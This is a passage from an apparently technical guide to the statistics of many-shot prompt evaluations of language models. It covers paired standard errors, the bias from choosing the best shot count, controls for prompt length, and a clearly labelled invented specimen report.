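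Extra shuffles of the examples can't replace extra questions. Ten shuffles on 250 questions produce 2,500 answers, but these aren't independent because the same 250 questions come up each time. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.8 points, which is too small. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, ten answers per question cut the standard error by 37% compared with one, and even an unlimited number could cut it by only 42%.

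The gap needs its own standard error, which the evaluator can calculate from the differences on individual questions. Suppose a model scores 70% with five examples and 80% with 500, on the same 250 questions. If 14% of the questions are right only with 500 examples and 4% only with five, the standard error of the ten-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14 + 0.04 - 0.10^2}{250}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 3.8 points. The paired calculation is more precise because a difficult question tends to be difficult with either prompt.

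This example uses one set of demonstrations. With $R$ shuffles, a reasonable approximation is

$$SE(G) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_q^2}{n} + \frac{s_d^2}{R}}$$

where $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the differences between questions, after averaging over shuffles, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the gap between shuffles. It slightly overstates the error, because some of the noise enters both terms. A mixed model, which estimates several sources of variation together, handles this better. NIST tested such models on results from 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks, and found that they quantified uncertainty more efficiently than the existing methods it compared them with.

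The standard error also needs correcting when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger. Before testing, the evaluator should also calculate how many questions the comparison needs. If 15% of the answers change between right and wrong, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap requires about 460 questions.

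These corrections seem necessary in practice. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, requires a confidence interval and its confidence level for every main result.

### The bias from picking the best score

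An evaluator who skips the development questions and reports the highest test score will usually overstate it, because the winning shot count is likely to have been lucky with the questions. Among eight equally good settings with independent, roughly normal errors, the largest error averages 1.42 standard errors. At 80% accuracy on 250 questions, the inflation is

$$1.42 \times 2.53 \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

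The few-shot score has no such bias, so even a completely flat curve would show an average gap of 3.6 points.

The bias is smaller when all eight settings use the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score together, which doesn't help one setting beat another. If every pair of errors has the correlation $r$, the inflation is $1.42 \times SE \times \sqrt{1-r}$:

| Correlation between errors | Inflation of the best of eight |
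|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| 0.8 | 1.6 points |
| 0.9 | 1.1 points |

The bias from choosing the highest score is largest when all eight settings are equally good. On a curve that rises by 30 points, the small shot counts have no chance of scoring highest, and the bias is minor compared with the gain. It matters most on a plateau, where the scores differ mainly by chance.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the same bias for the top models on 14 benchmarks at between 0.09 and 3.86 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It studies systems that repeatedly pick the best of several rewrites by their scores on 8 to 256 questions. The experimenters tested the winners on 600 other questions and found that the original scores were too high by about as much as sampling noise would predict.

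If there are too few questions for a separate development set, the correction by Xu and colleagues could be used instead. With 250 test questions, for example, the evaluator would draw 143 at random, allowing repeats, and find the best shot count on that sample. The evaluator would then subtract that count's score on all 250 questions from its score on the sample, average the difference over several thousand samples, and multiply by $\sqrt{143/250}$ to adjust for the smaller sample. Subtracting the result from the best score removes most of the bias. When Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half the questions and rescoring them on the other half, it reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It wouldn't correct for a lucky set of examples, though, since it resamples only the questions.

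Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the score of the setting that happened to do best from the score that the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, would get on new questions. The second score is usually more useful for elicitation, because another team would have to choose a shot count too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals that hold for a range of tuning budgets at once. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about the overall shape of a shot-count curve likewise needs intervals that hold for all the shot counts at once, because with eight independent 95% intervals, there is a 34% chance that at least one misses the true value. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes tests for more than two systems on the same questions, which an evaluator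 could use to check whether the score varies with the shot count at all.

### More examples or just a longer prompt

Every added example makes the prompt longer, and length alone can change the score. Bertsch and colleagues cite work by Levy and colleagues in which extra input lowered performance on some simple tasks. The curves Bertsch and colleagues measured rarely fell, but the benefit of new examples could have outweighed any harm from the added length.

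An evaluator can separate the two by padding the few-shot prompt with irrelevant text until it is as long as the many-shot prompt. Let $S(k, L)$ be the score with $k$ examples in a prompt of $L$ tokens. The change from $k$ to $N$ examples then has two parts:

$$S(N, L_N) - S(k, L_k) = \underbrace{S(k, L_N) - S(k, L_k)}_{\text{longer prompt}} + \underbrace{S(N, L_N) - S(k, L_N)}_{\text{more examples}}$$

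Suppose a model scores 70% with ten examples, 64% with the same ten and a lot of padding, and 80% with a thousand examples. The extra length lowers the score by 6 points, and the extra examples raise it by 16. A shorter prompt with well-chosen examples might therefore score above 80%.

The result may depend on what the padding contains and where it goes. Ordinary prose on an unrelated subject is safer than examples of another task, which could mislead the model about what to do. Putting all the padding at the start keeps the ten examples close together and near the question, while putting it between the examples spreads them out as in the long prompt. It would be sensible to try both placements and report both scores if they differ.

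Repeating examples makes it hard to separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of the number of examples. When Zou and colleagues filled the remaining space with copies, the prompt grew but the number of different examples didn't, so any fall in the score could come from the length or the repetition. Copying only some of the examples also gives those examples extra weight.

The curve should stop when the evaluator runs out of different examples. A prompt with repeated examples can still serve as a separate control. Comparing it with a prompt padded to the same length with prose would show whether the copies themselves lower the score.

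### The best score, the largest count, and curves that are still rising

The score at $N^*$ is the one to report when measuring how well the model can do. The score at the largest count better measures how well the model uses a full prompt, or what a user would get by pasting in every available example. A report on elicitation should give both, because a large difference between them suggests that too many examples can lower performance.

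Bertsch and colleagues list both the best score and the score at the largest shot count for every model and dataset, though they pick the best score using the test questions. With random examples, the two scores differed by at most 2.3 points across 25 combinations of model and classification dataset, and in 13 of these the largest count was also the best. The difference was greater when a search formula chose the examples. The original Llama-2 then reached 90.8% on TREC at its best count but only 85.6% at the largest. Readers need both scores to see how well the model can do and that its accuracy fell by about five points with more examples.

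If the largest shot count has the highest score, the curve may still be rising, but this can also happen by chance. On a flat curve measured at eight counts, it happens about one time in eight. A better test is the gain over the last doubling, with a paired confidence interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the report can state: "The score was still rising at 1,000 examples. It gained 3 points over the last doubling (95% interval 1 to 5), so longer prompts may score higher."

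The evaluator should call the curve flat only if the whole interval lies within a margin fixed in advance, such as two points either way. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, since a small test gives a wide interval whatever the curve does. If 10% of the answers change over the last doubling, the evaluator needs about 1,000 questions to get an interval that narrow. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the result is inconclusive. Even a curve that is flat over the last doubling may rise later, as the Bayesian law shows.

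Readers need the score at each shot count and a confidence interval, as the DROP results from Upasani and colleagues show. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 10.8 without examples, 13.1 with four, 14.2 with 16 and 15.8 with 32. It gained more from 16 to 32 examples than from four to 16, so 15.8 is a poor estimate of its limit, although without a confidence interval we can't be sure that the last gain is real.

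The report should also explain why testing stopped. If the context window was full, nobody can add more examples of the same length to that model's prompt. If the evaluator ran out of examples or money, someone with more of either could continue.

### A specimen report on invented data

The details and numbers in this example are invented. The task is to send each resident's letter to the right one of a city council's 40 departments.

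| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, fixed version, 128,000-token window, one provider |
| Solved items | 1,400 prompt examples, 400 development questions, 1,000 test questions, no overlap |
| Instruction | Answer format and all 40 department names, in every prompt except the plain baseline |
| Few-shot count in question | 5, fixed before testing |
| Example sets | First $N$ examples of five random shuffles, not balanced by department |
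| Order check | Each set of 640 examples in a second order; scores changed by 0.5 points on average |
| Reason for stopping | Too few different examples for another doubling |

The scores are averages over the five shuffles, except at zero. The standard errors cover both the test questions and the choice of examples.

| Examples | Average per department | Prompt tokens | Development score (%) | Test score (%) | Standard error (points) | Invalid answers (%) |
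|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, plain prompt | 0 | 40 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 1.6 | 31.0 |
| 0, format and labels | 0 | 300 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 550 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1,300 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 4,300 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 320 | 8 | 16,300 | 79.5 | 78.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 640 | 16 | 32,300 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,280 | 32 | 64,300 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

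*Elicitation gap (invented example).* We used the development questions to choose a shot count of 640. On the test questions, Model A scored 80.3% with 640 examples and 65.1% with five, a gap of 15.2 points (95% interval 12.0 to 18.4). The highest test score was 81.0%, but we did not use it to calculate the gap.

*Source of the gain (invented).* When Model A used the five-shot prompt to label the 635 additional examples itself, it scored 70.9%, so about 6 points of the gap did not require any more correct answers. The other 9 points may come from new information in the correct labels or from better recognition of the task.

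*Prompt length (invented).* Five examples padded with unrelated prose to 32,300 tokens scored 63.0%. The longer prompt therefore lowered the score by about 2 points, and the additional examples raised it by about 17.

In this invented example, Model A scored 81.0% at the largest count, 1,280 examples. The gain from 640 to 1,280 examples was 0.7 points (95% interval −1.0 to 2.4). We had set a margin of 2 points either way for calling the curve flat. The interval includes zero but extends past that margin, so we cannot tell whether the curve was flat or still rising. The prompt filled only half the context window, so someone with more solved letters could test a longer prompt.
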